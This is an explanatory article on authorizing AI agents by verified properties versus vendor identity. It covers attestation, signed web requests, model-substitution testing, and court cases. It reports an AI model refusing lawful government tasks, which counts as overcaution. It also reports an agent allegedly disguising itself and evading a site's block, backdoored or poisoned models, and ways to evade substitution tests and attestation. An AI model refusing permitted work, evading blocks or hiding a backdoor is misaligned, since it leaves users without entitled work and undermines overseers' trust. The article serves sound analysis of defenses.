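# Authorizing AI systems by verified properties rather than by vendor or model identity

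## What it means to authorize an AI system

In computer security, authorization is the decision whether someone or something may carry out a particular operation, such as opening a file or sending a payment. An AI system needs authorization once it does more than answer questions. For example, a firm may want an assistant to read its mail and pay its bills, or a shopping platform may have to decide whether software can buy things for its customers. The firm, platform or authority that makes the decision is called the relying party.

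Most of the systems in question are agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint document of the US standards institute and two security agencies, defines an agent as at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools for taking actions. (The document writes "SI", for super intelligence, where most of the literature has AI.)

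A relying party can authorize an AI system based on its identity or its properties. Identity-based authorization admits a system because its vendor, model or signing key is on an approved list. Property-based authorization admits any system, whoever made it, if there is acceptable evidence that it has the required properties.

### Who is asking, and what is allowed

Authentication establishes who made a request. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, who developed a logic of access control, give the example of a user who wants his files deleted and must be able to prove that the command is his and not an intruder's. Authorization settles whether the request may go ahead. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) states the authorization question for agents as whether a particular agent may perform a particular action, on behalf of a particular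 person or organization, at a particular time. Authentication only identifies the parties, and it must identify both the agent software and the human who delegated the task.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes an architecture for agents that work across organizations. Each agent signs its requests with a private cryptographic key, and its identifier is a hash (a short fingerprint computed from data) of the matching public key. With no defence in place, an attacker without credentials failed only 20% of the time, when the model itself happened to refuse. When the system required a valid signature, the attacker failed every time. But a signature shows only that the request came from a holder of the key. An agent that misreads an invoice and pays the wrong supplier will still sign the payment correctly, so the architecture also checks each of the agent's tool calls against a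 policy.

With ordinary software, the two questions are fairly easy to separate. A payroll program makes the same few requests every month, and an administrator can grant exactly those. Its user gives instructions through buttons and forms, which South describes as "a clear, auditable grant of intent". An agent may instead receive a scanned invoice and a spoken instruction, and has to infer from them what the user has authorized, which a login protocol does not cover.

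The administrator also cannot list the agent's actions beforehand. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, warns that agents can unpredictably try several paths to a goal and, if their access is broad, use unexpected tools or data, or even delete entire datasets. The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving a program only the rights its task requires. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), asks readers the open question of how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

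Problems can also develop over a series of steps. *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* (Madhira, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an IT operations agent that orders from an outside vendor without involving the procurement department. Even if the firm knows exactly which agent placed the order, the order has bypassed its financial controls. In another of Madhira's examples, an agent may place orders of up to $2,000 each but no more than $50,000 in total per week. Checking each request in isolation cannot enforce the weekly limit, which requires a running total.

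### The two admission rules

Let *x* be the system that seeks access, *L* the relying party's list, and *P* the set of properties it requires.

- Identity rule: admit *x* if id(*x*) ∈ *L*.
- Property rule: admit *x* at time *t* if, for every *p* ∈ *P*, there is acceptable evidence that *x* has *p* at *t*.

Under the identity rule, the relying party authenticates the system and then looks it up. The identifier id(*x*) may be a vendor's name, a model version, a signing key or a hash of the program. *Logical Attestation* (Sirer, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2011) groups lists of names, vendor signatures and program hashes together because in each case the relying party trusts the program "by fiat". Even with a hash, which looks more rigorous than a name, somebody still had to decide that the program was acceptable.

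Their own experimental operating system can also grant access based on what a program is able to do. For example, a file may hold sensitive contents that must not leak to the disk or the network. One policy would admit a client program because a particular company has certified its hash as trustworthy. Another would have a separate program trace the communication links between running processes, and would admit the client if none of them leads to the disk or the network. A client that nobody has heard of can qualify under the second policy.

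The property rule long predates AI agents. In *Decentralized Trust Management*, Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy (1996) treated it as a distinct security problem to determine whether a set of credentials satisfies a policy and when to defer to third parties. In *Automated Trust Negotiation*, Winsborough, Seamons and Jones wrote of "property-based authentication and authorization" between strangers on the web, and argued that identity doesn't help strangers because it presumes that the parties already know each other. Their credentials are an issuer's signed assertions about an owner, and need not name the owner. A server that receives too few credentials returns its policy, and the client selects credentials that satisfy it.

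The property rule closely resembles attribute-based access control, which is now established practice. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) defined it for US federal agencies as evaluating attributes of the requester, the resource, the operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions against a policy. A vendor's name can also be an attribute, so the identity rule is formally the special case in which *P* contains one property, membership in *L*. Lists are seldom arbitrary, since someone has usually looked into a vendor before adding it. In practice, though, a list records an earlier judgment of a whole vendor or product, whereas the property rule requires a judgment of each stated property at the time of access.

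Existing tools mix identity and properties. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, describes SPIRE, a program that issues identities to running software. SPIRE first checks properties of the requesting process, such as the user account it runs under and the hash of the package it came in. These checks establish which process is making the request, but not whether it will keep a copy of an invoice.

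The property rule is the more demanding of the two. It needs a property precise enough to be true or false, evidence that bears on it, and someone whom the relying party trusts to judge that evidence. "Handles data responsibly" is not precise enough. Evidence can also go out of date, which is why the rule includes *t*. Sirer and colleagues give the example of a signed statement that a user has consumed less than 80% of her storage quota, which can become false while programs still rely on it. Winsborough and colleagues let trust in the judge run along a chain, though each link adds a party that may be mistaken. For example, if the relying party trusts A's word that B buys shipping services, then B is presumably in a position to know that C is a shipper.

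*KedgeFlow* (2026), a design for controlling agents inside firms, turns the rule into a procedure. An agent's proposal specifies who is asking, the action and its exact parameters, and the software checks the proposal and its supporting evidence against the policy. The software requests more evidence if any is missing and denies the proposal if it violates a requirement, and the agent may not act in either case. A list of approved vendors cannot distinguish these cases, because it omits both vendors that failed a review and vendors that nobody has reviewed.

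### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose a vendor that a firm has never dealt with offers an assistant that reads invoices and pays suppliers. The firm sets three requirements:

- The assistant can open one mail folder, and can make payments of at most $5,000 each, only to payees on the firm's list.
- The vendor deletes the contents of every invoice within 24 hours.
- A person approves any payment above $500.

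Under the identity rule, the firm either rejects the assistant or starts a review of its vendor, because the vendor is not on the list. Under the property rule, the firm can authorize the assistant even though its vendor is little known, provided there is evidence that the assistant has the required properties. A $300 payment to a listed supplier then goes through, a $1,200 payment waits for an employee's approval, and a $6,000 payment is blocked even if an employee approves it.

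Writing the requirements down this way also makes their gaps easier to see. Twenty payments of $450 could go out without anyone's approval, for a total of $9,000. If that worries the firm, it needs a cumulative limit like Madhira's. The word "contents" is also vague. It might mean only the scanned file, or it might also include the supplier's bank details that the assistant extracted from it, or text in an error log.

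Official guidance does not yet help much with such a vendor. Booth and colleagues limit NIST's project to agents inside enterprises, where control is greater, and leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses to their paper and mentions a planned demonstration project. NCCoE was still inviting comments on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, in November 2026.

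### Model, agent software, host and vendor

"The assistant" refers to several things, and each of the firm's requirements concerns different ones. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model works out what to do next. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, and the scaffold gives the model its tools and memory. The harness and scaffold together make up the agent software. All of this runs on a host, a term that here covers both the computer or cloud service and its operator. The vendor is the company that offers the product, including its staff, contracts and backups.

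These parts may belong to different companies. The invoice vendor may rent its model from an AI laboratory and its servers from a cloud provider. An invoice then passes through machines run by all three companies, and any of the three could keep a copy. The 24-hour rule therefore has to bind all of them, and approving the model would do little to establish that they follow it.

Reid and colleagues place human approval checkpoints in the harness, so a vendor could remove them in a routine software update without changing the model. Checking a list of approved models would not reveal the change. Other properties belong mainly to the model, such as how readily it follows a malicious instruction hidden in the text of an invoice.

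What an agent can access depends partly on its host. NIST notes that people often run agents on their own computers under their own user accounts, which lets the agent impersonate the user and gives it broad access. If an employee installed the invoice assistant that way, it could open whatever the employee can open, not just the one folder it was limited to.

### Four grades of evidence

The property rule speaks of "acceptable" evidence, and evidence comes in four grades, which differ in whom the relying party has to believe.

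An enforced property is one that the relying party imposes itself, so it does not need the vendor's word. An attested property is supported by signed evidence from hardware or from a measured program, meaning one identified by its hash. Remote attestation, by which a computer gives a distant party signed evidence of the software it is running, produces evidence of this grade. An audited property is one that an outside examiner has checked and vouches for. A declared property rests only on the assertion of the vendor or of the system itself.

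| Requirement | Enforced | Attested | Audited | Declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One folder; payments of at most $5,000 to listed payees | Yes, by the firm's mail and payment systems | Possible, but adds little | Possible, but adds little | Possible, but adds little |
| Deletion within 24 hours | Not once the contents are on the vendor's machines | In part: which program handled them | Yes, for the period examined | Yes, in a contract or privacy policy |
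| Human approval above $500 | Yes, if the firm's payment system holds the payment | If the vendor's software holds it: which version is running | Yes, by testing the vendor's software | Yes |

The access requirement is the easy one to meet, because the mail server and the payment system belong to the firm or follow its instructions, and they can block anything outside the limits. One way to enforce the limits is to give the assistant a capability, an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants specified rights to it. Even if the vendor were careless or dishonest, the assistant could not send $6,000.

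The firm has no comparable control over deletion. Once the text of an invoice is on somebody else's computer, the firm cannot observe that no copy remains. Attestation can establish that a particular program received the text, but somebody must also have verified that this program deletes what it receives and that no copy leaves by another route. An auditor can examine more, including backups and staff access, but only for the period and machines that the audit covers. Neither attestation nor audit is always the stronger evidence, because signed evidence can be minutes old but concern one narrow fact, while an audit report may cover a whole company but be eleven months old. The firm could raise deletion to the enforced grade by running the assistant on its own machines, if the vendor allows it.

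The firm then has to choose a minimum grade for each requirement. It can reasonably insist on enforcement for the payment limits, which are easy to enforce. Insisting on enforcement for deletion too would rule out every assistant that processes invoices on a vendor's servers, including those from the best-known vendors, so the firm will probably accept an audit for deletion, or attestation where a vendor offers it.

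The grade for human approval depends on the location of the confirmation hook, the point at which an action is held until a person approves it. If the firm's payment system holds every payment above $500, the requirement is enforced, and the vendor's software can't skip the step or forge the approval. If the hook is in the vendor's harness, the firm must rely on attestation, audit or the vendor's word. Even enforcement guarantees only that an employee clicked "allow", not that the employee considered the payment. NIST warns that people who get many such requests learn to click by reflex.

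## Approving systems by vendor, model or signed identity

The simplest form of identity-based authorization is a list that an administrator keeps. The list either permits only the items on it (an allowlist) or permits everything except them (a blocklist). A firm may need separate lists for the AI applications that employees can install, the models that its own software can call, and connectors, the programs through which an assistant reaches a calendar, a database or a payment system.

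An allowlist typically works like this:

1. An employee asks for a product that is not on the list.
2. A reviewer looks into the vendor, for example its contract terms, its security audits and the countries where it stores data.
3. If the review goes well, an administrator adds an identifier to the list, such as a product name, a model version, a web address or a hash.
4. From then on, software compares each request with the list and lets it through if the identifier matches.

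The firm judges a product during the review, but it may go on matching the product's identity for years, and the product can change in the meantime. A connector's operator can replace the program behind an approved address, and a model name that means "the latest version" will refer to a new model after each release. The firm can list hashes instead, but then it has to repeat the review whenever the vendor fixes a bug. It also can't compute the hash of a program that runs on the vendor's servers.

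*AI Identity* distinguishes four things an identity can refer to: the trained model, the agent (a model set up with particular instructions and tools), the running process, and the authority a person has delegated. An attacker who slips instructions into an agent's prompt or steals its credentials doesn't change the model, so the agent still matches a list of approved models. The survey cites a finding that 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for programs. If ten agents share a key, a firm can't tell from the key which of them sent a payment, and it can't shut one out without shutting out the other nine.

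### Agents that sign their web requests

A firm chooses what goes on its own network, but a public website gets requests from agents it has never heard of. Traditionally, the site can identify them only by the name each program sends with its request. Sites often ban bots by this name, for example by refusing any program that gives its name as GPTBot (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*), but any program can send any name.

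Web Bot Auth replaces the name with a digital signature. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google drafted the protocol for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a directory on its web domain. The agent signs its requests with the private key. With each signature, it sends the directory's address, a list of the parts of the request that the signature covers, and the times when the signature takes effect and expires. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature and the times to confirm which domain's key signed the request.

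That completes authentication. The website then looks up the domain on its own list, and may admit one company's shopping agent while refusing another's.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key recently signed specific parts of a request to a specific website. It doesn't reveal who the customer is, since a company that runs agents for thousands of people can sign for all of them with one key. It also doesn't prove that the customer wanted the purchase.

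The draft protocol requires the signature to cover the website's name, but not the body of the request. If an operator signs only the minimum, someone who finds a signed request in a leaked log could attach its signature to a different request to that site until the signature expires. The site can prevent this by requiring each signature to include a number that works only once.

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, notes that standards have not always distinguished a piece of software from a particular running instance of it. The difference matters when an agent creates a subagent to do part of a task, because it is unclear what a website needs to know about the subagent. In Flanagan's view, knowing which software is making a request reveals "remarkably little" about whether to allow it.

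### Whether a site may demand identification

Web Bot Auth helps only with agents that choose to sign. *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns an agent that allegedly hid what it was. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose built-in assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued in federal court in California in November 2025 under the federal computer-intrusion statute and its California counterpart. It alleged that the assistant passed itself off as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that Perplexity had issued an update to get around a technical block. Perplexity argued that the assistant acts for customers on their instructions, and so has whatever permission they have.

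In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon at a preliminary stage and barred the assistant from the password-protected parts of the site. She reasoned that it entered accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's authorization. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put her order on hold later that month. Neither order settled the merits of the case.

On Chesney's view, a site can in effect require agents to identify themselves, because it may refuse those that don't. This would make a list much easier to enforce, but a site could also use it against competitors. Flanagan points out that an agent which compares prices and completes a purchase without its user seeing an advertisement threatens some existing business models. (Security researchers had a similar worry in 2004, that lists of approved software configurations would shut out rival vendors.)

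A site could also require identification without keeping a list of vendors. Any vendor's product can identify itself as an agent, so a shop that only wants to tell agents from people could admit every agent that does. South and colleagues propose something similar for social media platforms, which would admit agents that act openly on behalf of verified users.

Identification can reduce those users' privacy. Flanagan gives the example of a person who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If several websites can link the agent's requests to each other and to that person, their operators could piece together much of this. Flanagan argues that a site may need to verify that an agent has authority to act, but not who gave it that authority.

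### Credentials that also describe the agent

An identity credential that contains more than a name blurs the distinction between identity and properties. South and colleagues propose a credential that the user issues to the agent, built on the protocols that already let people grant an application access to their calendar. A website that receives it can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has granted it the necessary permissions. The credential can also describe the agent's capabilities and known weaknesses.

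A medical example shows why describing an agent in its credential might help. A physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the physician's ordinary credentials, and the portal gives it every patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it produces a diagnosis without the video. It adds a standard caveat that it did not use all the available information, but the physician overlooks the caveat. If the credential had stated that the agent was text-only, the portal could have requested a human review of the video.

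In that example, the portal acts on a property, regardless of the vendor's name. But the credential's signature only proves who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since. If only the vendor asserts that the agent can't process video, the property is still just declared. It becomes audited if an outside examiner tests the agent and signs the result.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, an identifier. Anyone dealing with that instance could use the identifier to look up information such as its safety certifications or whom to contact to shut it down. The paper compares this to aviation, where an identifier picks out one Boeing 747 and also leads to information about other aircraft of the same type. It considers IDs most warranted where a system can have large effects, as when it makes financial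 transactions.

The firm in the earlier example could use such an ID for its invoice assistant. If the ID leads to an auditor's certificate that the vendor deletes invoices within 24 hours, the firm can rely on the auditor even though it has never heard of the vendor. The certificate must be linked to an identity, or any program could present it, and that link may be weak. *AI Identity*, for example, criticizes model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training and intended use, because they provide no cryptographic guarantee that the model in service is the one described.

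### What a list does well

Once the review is over, an employee can check the list in seconds to see whether a tool is allowed. The firm doesn't need a laboratory or a theory of how the product works.

A list also names someone who can be held responsible. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent. Suppose an employee of the invoice vendor copies a supplier's bank details by hand on the day they arrive and sells them. The vendor still deletes the invoice on time, the assistant stays within its payment limits, and a person approves every large payment. All of the firm's requirements are met, but they don't help it recover the loss, whereas a contract with a known company that has assets and a reputation would help.

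Excluding a vendor can also be fast. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reports that the government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, the General Services Administration suspended it on a shared AI platform, and the Department of Homeland Security had firewall blocks set up. Most of the agencies that issued such orders did so within hours. The same speed would be useful if a vendor disclosed that intruders had tampered with its model. Removing a product from systems that depend on it takes longer, and the Pentagon gave its components 180 days to do so.

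The strongest argument for approving systems by identity is that some risks don't show up in any test of the current product. A developer could train a model to behave well until a certain phrase appears, and a tester who never tries that phrase will miss the behavior. A supplier could also ship a harmless version today and a harmful update next year, perhaps because its government ordered it to.

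The chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China make this argument by comparing Chinese AI models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about the two companies in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay to remove it. Testing a router in 2012 would not have revealed what the Chinese government might ask of its manufacturer in 2020. A relying party that worries about whether a supplier will stay trustworthy therefore has to look at who the supplier is.

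### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Two US courts have considered a version of this argument and reached opposite results. By 2025 Anthropic had passed some of the most demanding vendor checks. The Pentagon (which the administration calls the Department of War) had granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

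The dispute was over contract terms. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These restrictions were only contractual, since Anthropic could not enforce them technically and had no direct view of how the Pentagon used the model. When Anthropic refused to drop them, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk in early March 2026, under two statutes. He had also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

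In a four-page memo justifying its decision, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior in the middle of an operation, and that the model could contain backdoors. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed model is static and that Anthropic can't access it, change it or shut it down. An update means replacing the whole model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new one before use. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might one day deliver a deliberately "poisoned" version.

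On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, who heard the challenge under one of the statutes, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it due process. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and many defense suppliers could in principle slip something into an update. In her view, Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. She also found that the statute, which concerns sabotage and subversion by an "adversary", is aimed at covert acts and not at open disagreement about a contract. A Pentagon under secretary who had called Anthropic hostile in the memo also weakened the government's case by writing to the company two days later that "we are very close here".

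On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The case fell under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief on Anthropic's side, the majority held that this law requires no hostile motive, so what mattered was what Anthropic does, "not *why* Anthropic does it". *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over the company's views on AI regulation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s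 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as directed at deception by "nefarious actors", and objected that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk once it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon finds unreasonable. AFPI, a policy institute that filed a brief for the government, argues instead that a company can't expect to be embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations.

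Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and as of November 20 the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The two concerns in this litigation call for different kinds of authorization. Whether a model refuses lawful tasks is a property the Pentagon can test for, and it varies between products from the same vendor. In the one refusal incident that the district court's order describes, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude. The version for national security users has a monitoring safeguard that cannot intervene. The Pentagon could also have required every bidder to accept "all lawful uses" and turned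 away those that refused, without labeling anyone a security risk. Lin stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose its vendors.

Testing might miss a poisoned update, so the Pentagon does have to judge the vendor on that risk. But since every vendor could poison an update, the Pentagon needs some evidence that this one is more likely to, and in Lin's court it offered little besides its quarrel with the vendor. Lists in general have this weakness, because the relying party can remove a name quickly and for any reason, including a bad one. A published requirement at least gives the vendor something specific to meet or dispute.

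### A vendor's name on another company's weights

Judging a system by its vendor also requires knowing who the vendor is. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download and run it. The House chairs found on November 20, 2026 that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track.

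Airbnb, for example, runs customized versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash told investigators that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. Neither company had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer or had paid one, so a government that searched purchasing records for Chinese suppliers would not find these developers. Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) names a third example, Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

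Suppose the invoice assistant's vendor built it on Qwen. The firm can still learn a lot from the vendor's name, including who receives the invoices, which country's courts have jurisdiction and whom to sue. The chairs accept that user data is much less likely to go straight to China if the model runs on American servers. Alibaba also can't change weights that the vendor has already downloaded, just as Anthropic can't change a model on the Pentagon's systems.

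The vendor's name does not reveal what training put into the weights. The chairs warn that Chinese models can differ in behavior and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. If they are right, the risk is in the weights, no matter who runs them. A blocklist naming Alibaba would not block the assistant, because the firm has no dealings with Alibaba.

One of the report's headings is "Know What Is Running", and the chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. To apply such a rule, an agency has to know which model each product was built from. In most cases it would rely on the vendor to disclose this, which makes the model's origin a declared property. A mistake can take a long time to correct. DoorDash estimates that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

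### Detecting a substituted model

Even an honest answer about which model a system uses can go out of date without anyone noticing. A firm that uses a model through an API sends text to a server and gets text back, and the operator can save money by switching to a cheaper model under the same name. Asking the model what it is doesn't help, because the operator can instruct it to give any answer.

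The alternative is to compare outputs statistically. Let *P* be the distribution of responses that the genuine model gives to a prompt, and *Q* the distribution that the API gives. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, estimate the distance between them:

MMD²(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

Here *x* and *x*′ are independent responses from the genuine model, *y* and *y*′ are independent responses from the API, and *k* measures how similar two responses are. The distance is zero if the two distributions are the same. It is positive if responses from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble responses from the other source. The researchers applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models, and responses from 11 of them differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. This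 need not mean fraud, since an operator may have compressed the model to run faster or set it up incorrectly. But labeling them all "Llama" in a list would have been somewhat inaccurate for about a third of the endpoints.

An operator can easily make substitution harder to detect by sending only a fraction *q* of requests to a cheaper model with distribution *R*. Then *Q* = (1 − *q*)*P* + *qR*, so MMD²(*P*, *Q*) = *q*² MMD²(*P*, *R*). If the operator substitutes the model in one request out of ten, the squared distance is a hundredth of its value under full substitution, and the tester needs roughly a hundred times as many responses to detect the change.

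In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried several detection methods against such evasions, and also considered compressed models and operators that recognize benchmark questions and answer those with the genuine model. Methods that use only the response text did poorly against subtle or adaptive substitution. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each word worked better, but many APIs don't disclose them.

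Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed a later test to be harder for an operator to spot. For each ordinary-looking prompt, the tester takes a single response from the API and ranks it among responses from a genuine copy of the model. If the API runs the same model, then over many prompts the ranks should be spread evenly. The tester still needs the genuine copy, so most users of proprietary models can't use the test. They can compare an API's responses with its earlier ones and notice a change, but they can't establish that the original model was the right one.

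Because checking outputs alone establishes little, Cai and colleagues suggest that operators run models in trusted execution environments. These are isolated areas of a processor that can produce signed evidence of the code inside them.

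## How remote attestation proves which software is running

A trusted execution environment (TEE) shields a program and its data from whoever operates the machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE lets one party run the chip (a cloud provider), another secure it (a processor maker such as Intel), and a third control the data (the customer). But a distant customer can't see whether the TEE is switched on or what is running in it, so the hardware also has to support remote attestation.

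Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, defined the usual terms for this procedure, and the IETF published them as RFC 9334. They divide the work among five main roles:

| Role | What it does | For the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence, a set of claims about itself | The server that runs the assistant |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester's hardware measures and signs correctly | The chip maker |
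| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | The vendor, or an auditor who examined the program |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues an attestation result | A checking service that the firm trusts |
| Relying party | Decides what to allow, based on the result | The firm |

One organization can fill several roles. A firm with enough expertise could run its own verifier, for example.

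### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the vendor runs the assistant in a TEE on a rented server, and an auditor has examined version 4.2 of the program. Before it sends an invoice, the firm wants to know that the server is running this version. The chip maker has already given the processor a private signing key and certified the matching public key. The auditor has computed the hash of version 4.2, *m*₀, and given it to the verifier as the reference value. The exchange then goes roughly like this:

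1. The processor loads the assistant into the TEE and computes its measurement, *m* = H(code), where H is the hash function.
2. The assistant generates a key pair. It keeps the private key inside the TEE and gives out the public key, *k*.
3. The verifier sends the server a nonce, *n*, which is a random number that it uses only once.
4. The hardware signs the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the assistant's public key, all joined together: σ = Sign(*m* ‖ *n* ‖ H(*k*)). The server sends this evidence to the verifier.
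5. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, checks that *n* is the number it just sent, and compares *m* with *m*₀.
6. If everything matches, the verifier issues a positive result. The firm applies its own policy to the result and, if satisfied, encrypts the invoice with *k*, so that only the assistant can read it.

On Intel's older SGX technology, a protected program called the quoting enclave holds the signing key and signs for the other protected programs, according to *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022).

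The signature prevents the server from making up a measurement, and the nonce prevents it from resending evidence that it recorded last month, before the vendor replaced the program. A signed timestamp could also show that evidence is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that many TEEs have no trustworthy clock. But the nonce shows only that the signature is recent. The processor may have taken the measurement weeks earlier, when the server started.

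Suppose the vendor changes one byte of the code, so that the program deletes invoices after 94 hours instead of 24. The new measurement will be completely different from *m*₀, and the verifier will reject it. The vendor can't get around this by having the program report *m*₀, because the processor computes the measurement itself.

The verifier would reject the new version even if the vendor had only corrected a spelling mistake in an error message. A hash doesn't show how different two programs are or whether the difference matters. Every release therefore needs its own review and reference value, as it would with a list of approved hashes.

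The evidence can take two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the firm, which forwards it to the verifier. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence directly to the verifier and gets back a signed result that it can show to many relying parties. A vendor with thousands of customers might prefer the passport model, partly because evidence reveals exactly which firmware a machine runs, which could help an attacker look for weaknesses. But a customer who accepts a passport has to decide how old the signed result can be.

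Tying the evidence to the connection has proved difficult. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption that websites use. The researchers tested seven ways of binding evidence to a connection, and none prevented an attack in which the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others. In the invoice example, the firm could correctly verify that a server was running version 4.2 and still send the invoice to a different machine.

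### What the evidence establishes

If the exchange works as intended, the firm knows that hardware with a key endorsed by the chip maker loaded software with the hash *m*₀ and signed the evidence after the verifier sent *n*. For TDX, a newer Intel technology, Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* adds that a remote party can confirm that the hardware isolation is on and the components it depends on are up to date.

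The firm doesn't yet know how the software behaves. An authentic copy of version 4.2 may still have a bug or follow a malicious instruction hidden in an invoice, so someone has to establish its properties separately.

The measurement also covers only what the hardware or software actually measured. A server starts in stages: code in permanent memory starts a small loading program, which starts the operating system, which starts the application. In what Birkholz and colleagues call layered attestation, each stage measures the next one before starting it. A common way to record these measurements is to keep a running hash, *r*, and to update it for each new component *c*:

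*r*ₙₑw = H(*r*ₒₗd ‖ H(*c*))

The final value depends on every measured component and the order in which they loaded. If one stage fails to measure something that can influence the program, the final value will be the same whether or not that thing is malicious.

This has happened in practice. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an Ethereum research forum post by an engineer at Ritual, which builds a blockchain network on TEEs, describes an attack called BadAML. When a virtual machine starts, its host gives it tables that describe the hardware and can contain code. The operating system runs this code with access to the protected memory. Google publishes signed measurements of the firmware for its protected virtual machines but no signed reference values for the tables. A customer could therefore verify the firmware and still be running a backdoor that came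 in through the tables.

A vendor can create a similar gap by accident. If the assistant reads its retention period from a settings file that nobody measured, the vendor can change that period from 24 hours to 94 without changing the program's hash. The same is true of the written instructions that an agent gives its model.

### Attesting an AI model

For an AI system, the firm may also want to know which model is running. The weights of a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and a server usually loads them after the program that runs them has started. That program can hash the weights as it loads them and add the result to the running hash, so the evidence identifies the model as well as the code.

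Remote attestation would largely solve the problem of substituted models from the previous section, since a single hash comparison would reveal even a slightly compressed version. It also works for proprietary models, because a developer can publish a model's hash without publishing its weights. But it requires the developer to publish the hash and the server's operator to offer attestation.

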